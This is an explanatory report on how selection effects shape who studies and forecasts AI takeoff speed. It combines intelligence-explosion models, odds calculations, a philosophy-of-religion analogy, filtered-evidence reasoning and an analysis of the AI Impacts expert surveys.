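# Selection effects on who studies and forecasts AI takeoff

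## What AI takeoff is and whose opinions on it are counted

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months to a couple of years, and a slow one many years or decades. The speed matters because it determines how long governments and the public would have to respond, and whether a country a few months ahead could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so the debate about its speed depends largely on the judgement of people who have chosen to think about it. Those people may differ from everyone else for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. This would be a selection effect, which is a difference between a group and the population it came from, caused by how people got into the group.

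### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and none

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes competing pictures of takeoff that start from the same assumption, that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. In the fast picture, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and within months this produces a system far more capable than any human. Factories and laboratories change little during those months. The new system then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken human researchers centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology.

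In the slow picture, AI also improves AI, but the process cannot run away until machines have also automated everything that goes into building the hardware. Change is more gradual, and its physical signs appear before the fully automated scientist does. This version still ends in an unrecognisable world within years, which puts it at the short end of the slow range. Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold neither view and expect no takeoff at all, because they think AI will make research only modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

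Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which are guesses about when human-level AI will arrive. A person can expect human-level AI in five years and still doubt that large changes will quickly follow.

Writers also put the markers in different places. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days and slow if it took decades or centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff by economic growth. In his definition, it is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts well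 before human-level AI and depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls this capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on some part of the world, which deployment decisions can hold back. The labels can mislead, because someone who expects world output to double in four years and then in one has a "slow" view by Christiano's definition, but many economists would consider that view extreme.

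### The intelligence explosion and HLMI

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the speedup as years of advances compressed into months or less.

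Surveys usually use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the starting point for takeoff. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Some of them then estimated how likely the rate of technological improvement was to rise dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI and within thirty. Giving a high probability for two years amounts to believing in a fast takeoff. Another question described an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years, a looser standard than the one Chan and colleagues use.

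### Why opinion carries so much weight

A weak form of the loop already operates. AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research, and by several measures progress has recently sped up. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and no clear idea of what data they would need to measure the loop. Chan and colleagues add that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies.

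Mathematical models fill part of the gap, but their results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has firmly established. Chan and colleagues give a simple case in which AI does all the research, so research labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, *A*. The parameter λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, so progress accelerates only if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

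Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so no explosion follows. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more.

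The form of the equation is also open to dispute. Ord shows that some plausible forms give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a fixed date. He also shows that for growth to reach infinity at a fixed date, the time per loop must shrink rapidly towards zero.

Bigger models also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose their inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the most detailed, has 33 parameters. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, changing one of the 33 could move the forecast arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The modellers' own forecast for that milestone was three to five years later than in their previous model, in significant part because they now expected AI to speed up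 research less before automation is complete.

### The groups

Five groups supply most of the judgements that journalists and policymakers quote.

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. They have long studied takeoff closely and know the arguments about it in detail. However, those outside AI companies cannot see the companies' internal research, and many safety researchers have built careers on a danger that a fast takeoff would make more urgent.

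Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems. AI Impacts defined the group more narrowly for its 2023 survey, contacting people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. One paper was enough to qualify, but a senior engineer who publishes nothing would not have been contacted. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field.

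Staff at AI companies have the best view of the next generation of models. They also have an incentive to promote those models, since their employers need to raise money. In addition, people who doubt the technology seldom set out to lead an AI company. 80,000 Hours discounts company leaders' forecasts for both reasons but doesn't dismiss them, because the leaders have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress.

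Economists know the long record of growth and innovation, including how often new technologies have met diminishing returns and bottlenecks. The equation above has a form common in their work on innovation. Few of them have inside knowledge of frontier AI systems. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, starts from the fact that many people in AI expect very dramatic change while many economists are doubtful.

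Superforecasters are people who were very accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the term covered anyone who had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, or who had been highly accurate on the public platform Good Judgment Open. They are practised at making numerical forecasts, but most know less about AI than the other groups do, and skill at forecasting near-term political questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

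These groups overlap. Chan and colleagues include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, academic machine-learning researchers and an economist, Anton Korinek, who is affiliated with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. "Expert" is an even looser category. Of the eight experts in the METR pilot, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field and three others had some research experience in machine learning, though all eight had experience of forecasting AI trends. METR warns that they do not represent AI specialists in general.

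### Where selection can act

In this report, a believer is someone who finds fast takeoff plausible and a doubter is someone who does not. Neither word implies that the person is wrong. Selection can change the mix of believers and doubters when people enter a field, when they write or speak in public, and when they answer a survey.

The first selection effect occurs when people enter the field, and it requires no dishonesty. *The Quality of Expertise* (Van Wesep, 2016) argues that people research a question when they believe the research will be fruitful. Even if everyone's guesses about that are right on average, those who act on a high guess are, as a group, too optimistic about the quality of their work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field, and even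 more likely to join the part of it that aims at human-level AI. That argument is about timelines. The reasoning extends naturally to takeoff speed, but any estimate of the size of the bias in timelines would not apply there.

Some views are also published more often than others, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons. People tend to state beliefs that they think others lack, which favours unusually late predictions as well as unusually early ones. People who expect something alarming soon talk about it more than people who expect it in a century. Later predictions can also go unrecorded because they aren't relevant to the topic. If ten authors each wrote a book about the year 2050, and each expected human-level AI in a different decade of this century, those who expected it before 2050 would mention it and be counted as having made a prediction,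 while the rest would write about something else. Similarly, an economist who expects no takeoff has little reason to publish a paper on the subject.

Selection effects should be weaker in surveys, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions. The remaining problem is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2023 survey for this bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, while Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey may have been skewed towards alarm.

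### Selection and learning

A learning effect is a change in a person's view caused by studying the question. It is easy to confuse with selection, because both can leave a field full of people who agree. Suppose twenty students in a class of a hundred find fast takeoff plausible. If those twenty go into AI safety and nobody changes their mind, their agreement adds nothing to what the class already thought. If twenty students picked at random go into the field instead, and all of them find fast takeoff plausible after studying the arguments, the field looks the same to an outsider, but the agreement is now evidence that the arguments persuade people who study them. (People might be persuaded for bad reasons, such as wanting to fit in with colleagues.) The useful comparison, which AI Impacts makes for timelines, is between the field's opinion and the opinion randomly chosen people would hold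 if they were well informed.

In real fields, expertise and selection both shape opinion, and opinions collected at a single time rarely separate them. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) asked why people working directly on human-level AI gave earlier dates for it than other AI researchers. The gap could come from expertise, selection, or the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. All three would produce similar curves, and Grace concluded that the shape of the data could not decide between them. The explanation matters because expertise would be a reason to give the specialists' forecasts more weight, while selection would be a reason to give them less.

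One claim about selection in the takeoff debate is that AI safety is full of people who find fast takeoff plausible, because they have more reason to make it their life's work than people who don't. If so, the opinions heard most often would be more favourable to fast takeoff than those informed people would hold if everyone studied the question. The size of the difference would depend on how much more likely believers in fast takeoff are to enter the field.

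The converse claim is that doubters are overrepresented in economics and mainstream machine learning, because believers leave for AI safety or the AI companies, and believers who stay risk looking like cranks if they speak up. Scepticism in these professions would then be partly a result of believers leaving or keeping quiet.

Critics of economists sometimes blame their training instead, as in the title of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. That would be a learning effect that leads away from the truth. One reply to that post objects that doubt about imminent superintelligence is the mainstream position almost everywhere in academia, and that a growing number of economists take transformative AI seriously. The two selection claims are compatible. When a believer leaves an economics department for an AI safety institute, the department becomes more sceptical and the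 institute less so, even though no one has learned anything.

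## How selection can skew the visible range of opinion

AI Impacts argued that optimists about timelines are more likely to enter AI research, and supported this by comparing public predictions of human-level AI in a dataset compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The median person working on AGI gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, and futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, but the samples for these last two comparisons were small and ambiguous.

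Selection would produce this pattern, but AI Impacts and Grace both conceded that it could have other causes. If expertise explains it, AGI researchers know something that other AI researchers don't, and it would be worth finding out what.

AI Impacts still set a rough limit on the bias, arguing that it is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts, because several plausible causes push AGI researchers towards early dates and few push the other way. But this argument fails if expertise pushes forecasts later. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is and adds ten years to their forecasts, selection must have created a thirty-year difference to leave a gap of twenty. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could shift forecasts in either direction, so its limit is a guess.

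Most of the bias should also be in the smaller group. If AGI researchers make up one in twenty AI researchers, and selection explains all of a twenty-year gap between their average forecast and that of other AI researchers, then the average across all AI researchers is nineteen years later than the AGI researchers' average and only one year earlier than the other researchers' average.

Selection into a job skews public opinion only when one group speaks publicly more than others. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in MIRI's dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. AI Impacts concluded that public predictions were probably too early by something like decades.

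For takeoff speed, the argument has four premises:

1. Before they study the question closely, people differ in how plausible they find a fast takeoff.
2. People who find it plausible are more likely to take up work on it.
3. Studying the question does not remove the difference they started with.
4. The public hears mostly from people who do that work.

If all four premises hold, the opinions that reach the public lean too far towards fast takeoff. The third premise is the easiest to overlook. A mathematical proof would lead believers and doubters to agree wherever they started. For a similar reason, AI Impacts limited its argument to predictions based on personal judgement rather than on a procedure others can check, and takeoff forecasts are mostly based on judgement too.

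### The odds formula

The strength of the second premise depends on the entry ratio, which is how many times likelier a believer is to enter the field than a doubter. Its effect follows from a short formula:

visible odds = population odds × entry ratio

The odds here are the number of believers divided by the number of doubters. Each group contributes its size multiplied by its rate of entry, so dividing the believers' contribution by the doubters' gives the formula.

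Suppose that 10,000 people could plausibly go into AI safety and that 1,000 of them hold a particular view. If 5% of these believers and 0.5% of the doubters enter, the field has 50 believers and 45 doubters. Because believers are ten times as likely to enter, the ratio of believers to doubters is ten times higher in the field than in the population. A view held by 10% of the population is then held by 53% of the field. This can happen without anyone turning doubters away, and even though 95% of believers choose other work.

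Now suppose that belief has no effect on entry. If 95 people enter the field at random, on average 9.5 are believers and 85.5 are doubters. If study then persuades just over 47% of the doubters, the field again has 50 believers and 45 doubters. A single survey would give the same result in both cases, and in any number of other combinations of selection and persuasion, including some in which studying the question makes people less likely to believe in a fast takeoff.

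| Entry ratio | Believers on entry | Effect of study | Believers in the field afterwards | Believers if the whole population studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% of doubters become believers | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 31% | 32% of doubters become believers | 53% | 38% |
| 10 | 53% | no change | 53% | 10% |
| 20 | 69% | 24% of believers become doubters | 53% | 8% |

The last column gives the figure an outsider wants to know, and it ranges from 8% to 53% for fields that look identical. Even these figures hold only if people outside the field would respond to the arguments as people inside it did, which is doubtful if the field attracts the people most easily persuaded by such arguments. To find out which row applies, we would need a record of what people believed before they entered the field, or a group of people who study the question without having chosen to.

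Belief also comes in degrees. Suppose that inclination to enter the field and belief in a fast takeoff both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the 5% of people most inclined to enter do so. Their inclination averages 2.06 standard deviations above the population mean. Multiplying by the correlation puts their average belief about one standard deviation above the population mean, so the typical member is more convinced than about 85% of people outside the field. The most convinced tenth of the population would make up about 39% of the field, equivalent to an entry ratio of a little under 6.

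With a correlation of 0.2, the shift falls to 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but only the top 0.1% enter the field, the shift rises to 1.7. This kind of selection can therefore skew opinion more in a small specialism than in a large profession, even if belief affects career choice equally in both.

### Why people enter and leave

People can work on fast takeoff without thinking it likely, just as an engineer can spend a career on dam failures while expecting nearly every dam to hold. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance may study it because so much would depend on it, and someone who gives it a 60% chance may be no more likely to enter the field. This weakens selection at the top of the range, but people who put the chance near zero still have no reason to enter, whatever the stakes.

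Suppose that 60% of a population gives fast takeoff no chance, 30% gives it a 10% chance and 10% gives it a 60% chance. The average is 9%. If the first group stays out of the field and the other two enter at equal rates, the average inside the field is 22.5%. In a survey, all members of this field would agree that fast takeoff is plausible, but three-quarters would say no if asked whether it is more likely than not. The wording of the question therefore affects how much selection shows up in the answers.

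Other people enter because they have seen good evidence. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post about experts in general that takes transformative AI as one of its examples, argues that this kind of selection can still skew opinion, even if experts are perfectly rational and share the same values and starting assumptions. They still come across different evidence, and they choose the field in which further research looks most valuable. If a field looks more valuable to people who accept its premises, it will fill up with people whose evidence happened to favour those premises.

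Suppose that each of 1,000 people sees one clue about takeoff speed, that clues point to the truth two times in three, and that people enter the field only if their clue points to a fast takeoff. Everyone in the field then believes in a fast takeoff whether or not one is coming, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. An outsider could still learn from the size of the field, because about 667 people enter if takeoff will be fast and about 333 if it won't. But the outsider would also need to know how many people saw a clue and didn't enter, which nobody records.

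A commenter on the post objected that, by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, rational people who know each other to be rational cannot go on disagreeing, so they would pool their evidence and the luck would cancel out. The reply was that this works only if they tell each other everything faster than new evidence comes in. Real researchers share evidence much more slowly than that, especially with people who have left for another subject. Still, some believers may have entered the field because of evidence that outsiders lack, such as the results of experiments inside an AI company. Discounting their views as the product of temperament alone would mean ignoring that evidence.

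Departures can also skew the range of opinion. If 5% of the remaining believers and 10% of the remaining doubters leave the field of 50 believers and 45 doubters each year without replacement, about 30 believers and 16 doubters are left after ten years, and the believers' share has risen from 53% to 66%. Departures can also hide learning. If ten of the original 50 believers instead study the question, become doubters and stay, a survey would show that 42% of the field believes. If those ten leave, the survey would show 47%, and the field would lose ten people who could have explained what was wrong with the case for fast takeoff.

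### Does selection bear on the truth?

Selection effects can remove a reason to expect a fast takeoff, but they don't make one less likely. The makeup of a field is evidence for a view only if it would probably have been different had the view been false. If the 53% figure is due only to who entered the field, it would have been the same whether or not the view was true, and an outsider should return to whatever they thought before hearing it.

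Philosophers have argued over the same problem in a field with better data. A 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, asked whether they believed in God. According to Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, 136 of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards theism. Of the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion, 34 (72%) did. A quarter of the theists had specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else. If study had changed nobody's mind, theists would have been about fifteen times as likely as other respondents to enter the subject.

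The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) took the result as a sign of expertise. On this reading, the people who have studied the arguments for theism in most depth are the most likely to accept them, so other philosophers should be less confident in their atheism. A survey by the philosopher Helen De Cruz revived the debate a few years later. According to exapologist's *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012), the main reply was that specialists had selected themselves and then judged the arguments with a bias towards their existing beliefs. De Cruz at first put her results down mainly to confirmation bias. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), a closer analysis of the individual arguments persuaded her that specialising in the subject made a difference too.

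In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) analysed answers to a later survey from 139 philosophers of religion, 61% of whom were theists. Religious upbringing or identity had drawn 44% of the respondents to the subject, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. Only 7% gave spreading or defending a faith as a motive. Some had changed their views, with 12.2% moving from religious belief to unbelief and 9.4% from unbelief to belief.

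The philosopher Adriano Mannino, whom Skeptic Ink quotes, had used similar figures from earlier work by De Cruz to test whether expertise or selection explained the theist majority. In those figures, 11.8% had moved towards atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% towards theism. Mannino reasoned that if expertise favoured theism, more people should convert to it than abandon it. Since the opposite was true, he concluded that selection had to explain the majority.

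The test has a flaw that would matter just as much for takeoff. It compares the number of people who converted each way, but a field with many more believers than unbelievers has many more people who could lose their belief. In De Cruz's 2018 figures, 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been religious. Of these 118 people, about 86 started as believers and 32 as unbelievers. Measured by rates rather than numbers, people moved towards theism, since about 34% of the original unbelievers gained a belief while about 14% of the original believers lost theirs.

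That evidence is too weak to support the expertise reading, because the rates rest on a couple of dozen conversions. Many of those who lost their belief did so as undergraduates, so some changes of mind came before any specialist study. An unbeliever who found religion as a student may have entered the field for that reason. The data also leave out philosophers who lost their faith and moved to another subject. Unbelievers who choose philosophy of religion may also be easier to persuade than those who never took an interest. Even a record of changes of mind cannot settle whether expertise or selection explains the opinions in a field when people choose whether to enter it and whether to stay.

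De Cruz also asked whether individual specialists should lose confidence on learning how they came to the subject. She adopted the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should revise a belief if learning about its causes gives them independent reason to think it mistaken. By that standard, self-selection gives specialists no reason to lose confidence. A Christian who took up philosophy of religion because of a Christian childhood has learned nothing to suggest that Christians reason badly about it. This is compatible with discounting a field's headcount, because De Cruz was asking what specialists should make of their own arguments. An outsider who has not examined the arguments and relies on how many experts accept them loses their only evidence once the headcount is discounted. De Cruz did warn specialists that they might mistake agreement among colleagues for agreement in the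 wider profession.

She was more worried about options that nobody had examined. Most philosophers of religion in her survey came from a Christian or post-Christian background, and the field mostly debated theism against scientific naturalism and ignored many other religious views. She compared this to choosing carefully among three answers to a puzzle, then finding that twenty-seven more had been on torn-out pages. Confidence in the chosen answer should fall even if the choice among the three was fair. A takeoff debate between people who expect an intelligence explosion within months and people who expect one within years would have the same weakness, because it would leave out the many sceptics who expect no explosion at all.

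Asking the wider profession instead of the specialists may not avoid selection effects. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a recent essay on the PhilPapers results, argues that selection has also shaped philosophy as a whole, so its atheist majority deserves no special deference either. The same could be true of machine learning and economics, whose members are convenient comparison groups for AI safety researchers but not random samples of informed people.

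### Selection among arguments

An outsider can weigh the arguments instead of counting experts, but selection affects the arguments too. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that a small and intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Sempere was objecting to very high estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070; Sempere's own estimate was about 10%. The argument also applies to takeoff speed because it concerns who looks for arguments, whatever the conclusion.

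In a discussion quoted in the post, members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, described how this skew could arise. A neuroscientist or machine-learning engineer who finds the case for AI risk absurd on first hearing will rarely spend years as a dissident in a field they think is mistaken, and will work on something else instead. If asked for objections, they would probably give weak ones that the other side had already answered. The strong objections they might have developed over years of work never get written. The group did not take this as proof that the worried side is wrong, and one member pointed out that defenders of evolution also have more prepared rebuttals than creationists do.

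A blog post that Sempere recommends describes a related process, in which people hear a case in steps and drop out when a step fails to convince them. Suppose that a case for fast takeoff has five steps and that each listener has an 80% chance of accepting each one. Only 41% of listeners hear the fifth step, and 80% of those accept it. Believers can truthfully say that most people who have heard the whole case agree with it, and that any sceptic rejected a step that four out of five listeners find reasonable. Yet if everyone heard all five steps, only 33% would accept them all.

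Suppose that six good arguments exist on each side of the takeoff debate, but the search for them has been uneven. Each argument for a fast takeoff had an 80% chance of being found and published, and each argument against had a 20% chance. A reader who finds every published argument will see, on average, 4.8 for and 1.2 against. If each argument should double the odds in favour of its side, a reader who starts at even odds will end up at about 12 to 1 for a fast takeoff, even if they judge every argument correctly. The full set of arguments would have left the odds even.

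Writers on the community blog LessWrong call this kind of material filtered evidence, which LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The standard treatment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability of a bias towards heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

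The probability that the coin is biased towards heads varies widely with the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report. If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they were, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89%. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three to name, the report shows little more than that there were at least three, and the probability is 59%. If the speaker reports every head and omits every tail, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%. A reader of arguments about takeoff is in the same position. "Here are five reasons to expect a fast takeoff" is strong evidence from someone who set out to list the best reasons on both sides and found only these, but much weaker evidence from someone who was looking for five reasons.

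A commenter who worked in research communications at MIRI replied at length to Sempere's post. The commenter accepted that selection exists but thought its effect was minor, because people had been arguing about AI risk for a long time and an imbalance of effort matters much less when they are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The example above partly supports this. If each new round of searching finds 80% of the remaining arguments on one side and 20% on the other, the tally is about 6 to 4 after five rounds and about 6 to 5.4 after ten. But the gap closes only if somebody keeps searching on the neglected side. The commenter also suggested that more effort had gone into arguments against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, like that spent on winning an office argument or writing a newspaper column. Here the commenter nearly concedes Sempere's point,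 because shallow searches tend to find arguments that already have answers.

The two then disagreed about how an outsider could recognise a filter. Sempere remarked that MIRI employed people to communicate its views, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say it was wrong. The commenter pointed to a list they had published of reasons to be less worried, and another reader answered that one post was little compared with everything else MIRI had written. The commenter's best reply was that volume alone proves nothing, because people who had studied the question fairly and concluded that the danger was extreme would also write a lot about it. MIRI began with the aim of building AGI as quickly as possible and became alarmed later, losing its first big donor in the process. That history counts against the idea that it was looking for reasons to worry from the start.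 But Sempere's complaint was that nobody had searched equally hard for the opposing arguments, and that could be true even if everyone had acted in good faith.

What an author concedes is a better guide to the credibility of their case than how much is written in its favour. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, observe that a theist could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God, so long as they think stronger evidence outweighs it, yet writers in the field almost never make such admissions. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could similarly grant that shortages of computing power are strong evidence against it, and a sceptic could grant that AI's growing role in AI research is strong evidence for it. Such admissions make the rest of an author's case more credible, because an author who was only looking for support would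 have left them out.

Yudkowsky also warns against using suspicion of filtering to dismiss any unwelcome argument. The risk of being misled is greatest for someone hearing one side of a question for the first time, because they do not know what the speaker has omitted. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side should give a new argument against it full weight. Yudkowsky adds that two opposed advocates are almost as good as one honest inquirer when a question has two sides, as in a trial, but that many real questions have more. dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a good one-sided case is still some evidence, because false claims are usually harder to argue for convincingly than true ones.

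Readers who discount a risk estimate for selection effects may also be repeating an adjustment the forecaster already made. An 80,000 Hours employee, commenting on Sempere's post in a personal capacity, wrote that people who put the risk at around 5% had often found the arguments persuasive and then lowered their estimate because of who was making them.

How much to discount a group's stated views depends on which filters affect that group. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* wanted to see those filters identified for doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups. In AI, the filters push in different directions. People who think a dangerous system would be easy to build have reason to keep their best argument private, because it would also be advice on how to build one. The MIRI commenter thought academics had little incentive to lean either way and a strong incentive to avoid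 the subject, since leading journals and conferences rarely took papers on it. The commenter thought the most important selection effect was in machine learning, where professional and social incentives favoured the view that the technology was not dangerous. Machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety, and it is the one outsiders most naturally defer to.

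## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Selection should bias surveys less than it biases published opinions. The main survey of machine-learning researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How ESPAI works

The 2023 survey contacted authors from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues report that they had about 21,800 names and 18,459 working email addresses, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML only, and 738 (17%) replied.

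The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. An earlier test on a small group had found that the payment raised the response rate. The invited researchers also received an announcement beforehand and several reminders.

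Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only about 300 people answered any one question about takeoff in 2023. An average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so some readers have been wrong to conclude from such numbers that most respondents skipped the awkward questions.

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could still have non-response bias. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

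### What researchers expected

In each round, separate random groups answered three kinds of question about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues give these median answers, each from between 213 and 386 people:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
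| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The question about AI becoming vastly better than humans within two years comes closest to the usual idea of a fast takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a better than even chance of it happening within thirty.

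AI Impacts lists all 299 answers to the 2023 question on the intelligence explosion argument, and they are widely split. The median answer was "about even chance", but only 24% of respondents chose it, while 29% thought the argument likely to be correct and 47% thought it unlikely. The share of respondents who count as believers is therefore 53% if it includes everyone who gave the argument at least an even chance, but 29% if it includes only those who thought it likely.

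The argument question is also easier to agree with than the others, since it allows nearly five years for the speedup and says only that it "could" happen. Someone could accept that and still doubt that the speedup would happen within two years of HLMI.

HLMI is also a late starting point, because it covers physical tasks such as wiring a house. If AI automates AI research long before it can wire a house, most of an intelligence explosion could be over before HLMI arrives. Someone who firmly expects a fast takeoff might therefore give a low probability of a dramatic speedup in the two years after HLMI, and that answer would count as doubt in the survey results.

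The takeoff medians hardly changed in seven years, although researchers changed their minds about timelines. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the combined forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Perhaps researchers learned something from ChatGPT and its successors about when HLMI would come but little about what would follow. Or the takeoff answers may be rough guesses. People tend to choose round numbers such as 10%, 20% and 80%, and a median can stay on a round number while the opinions on either side of it shift.

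Answers to ESPAI's timeline questions depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked when machines could do every task gave a combined date of 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. The date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the two sets, took medians instead of averages, and arrived at 2073. Wording and analysis can therefore move a forecast by decades without any change in who answers, and the same caution applies to the takeoff questions.

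The 2024 survey might show whether opinion on takeoff has changed. Katja Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer critics of the survey. It described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and still did in June 2026.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The 2023 survey made headlines for finding that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Critics replied that people worried about AI might have been more likely to answer. Most of the criticism that Scientific American reported was about the questions' wording and AI Impacts' funders, some of whom have campaigned on extinction risk. But two of the researchers the magazine interviewed had been invited and did not take part, for reasons that show how selection could work.

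Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist. Two of the three kinds of takeoff question make this assumption. A researcher who considers HLMI impossible can't say so when answering them, and may prefer not to answer at all.

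Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because it was an email from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their views known. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the two main conferences on AI ethics.

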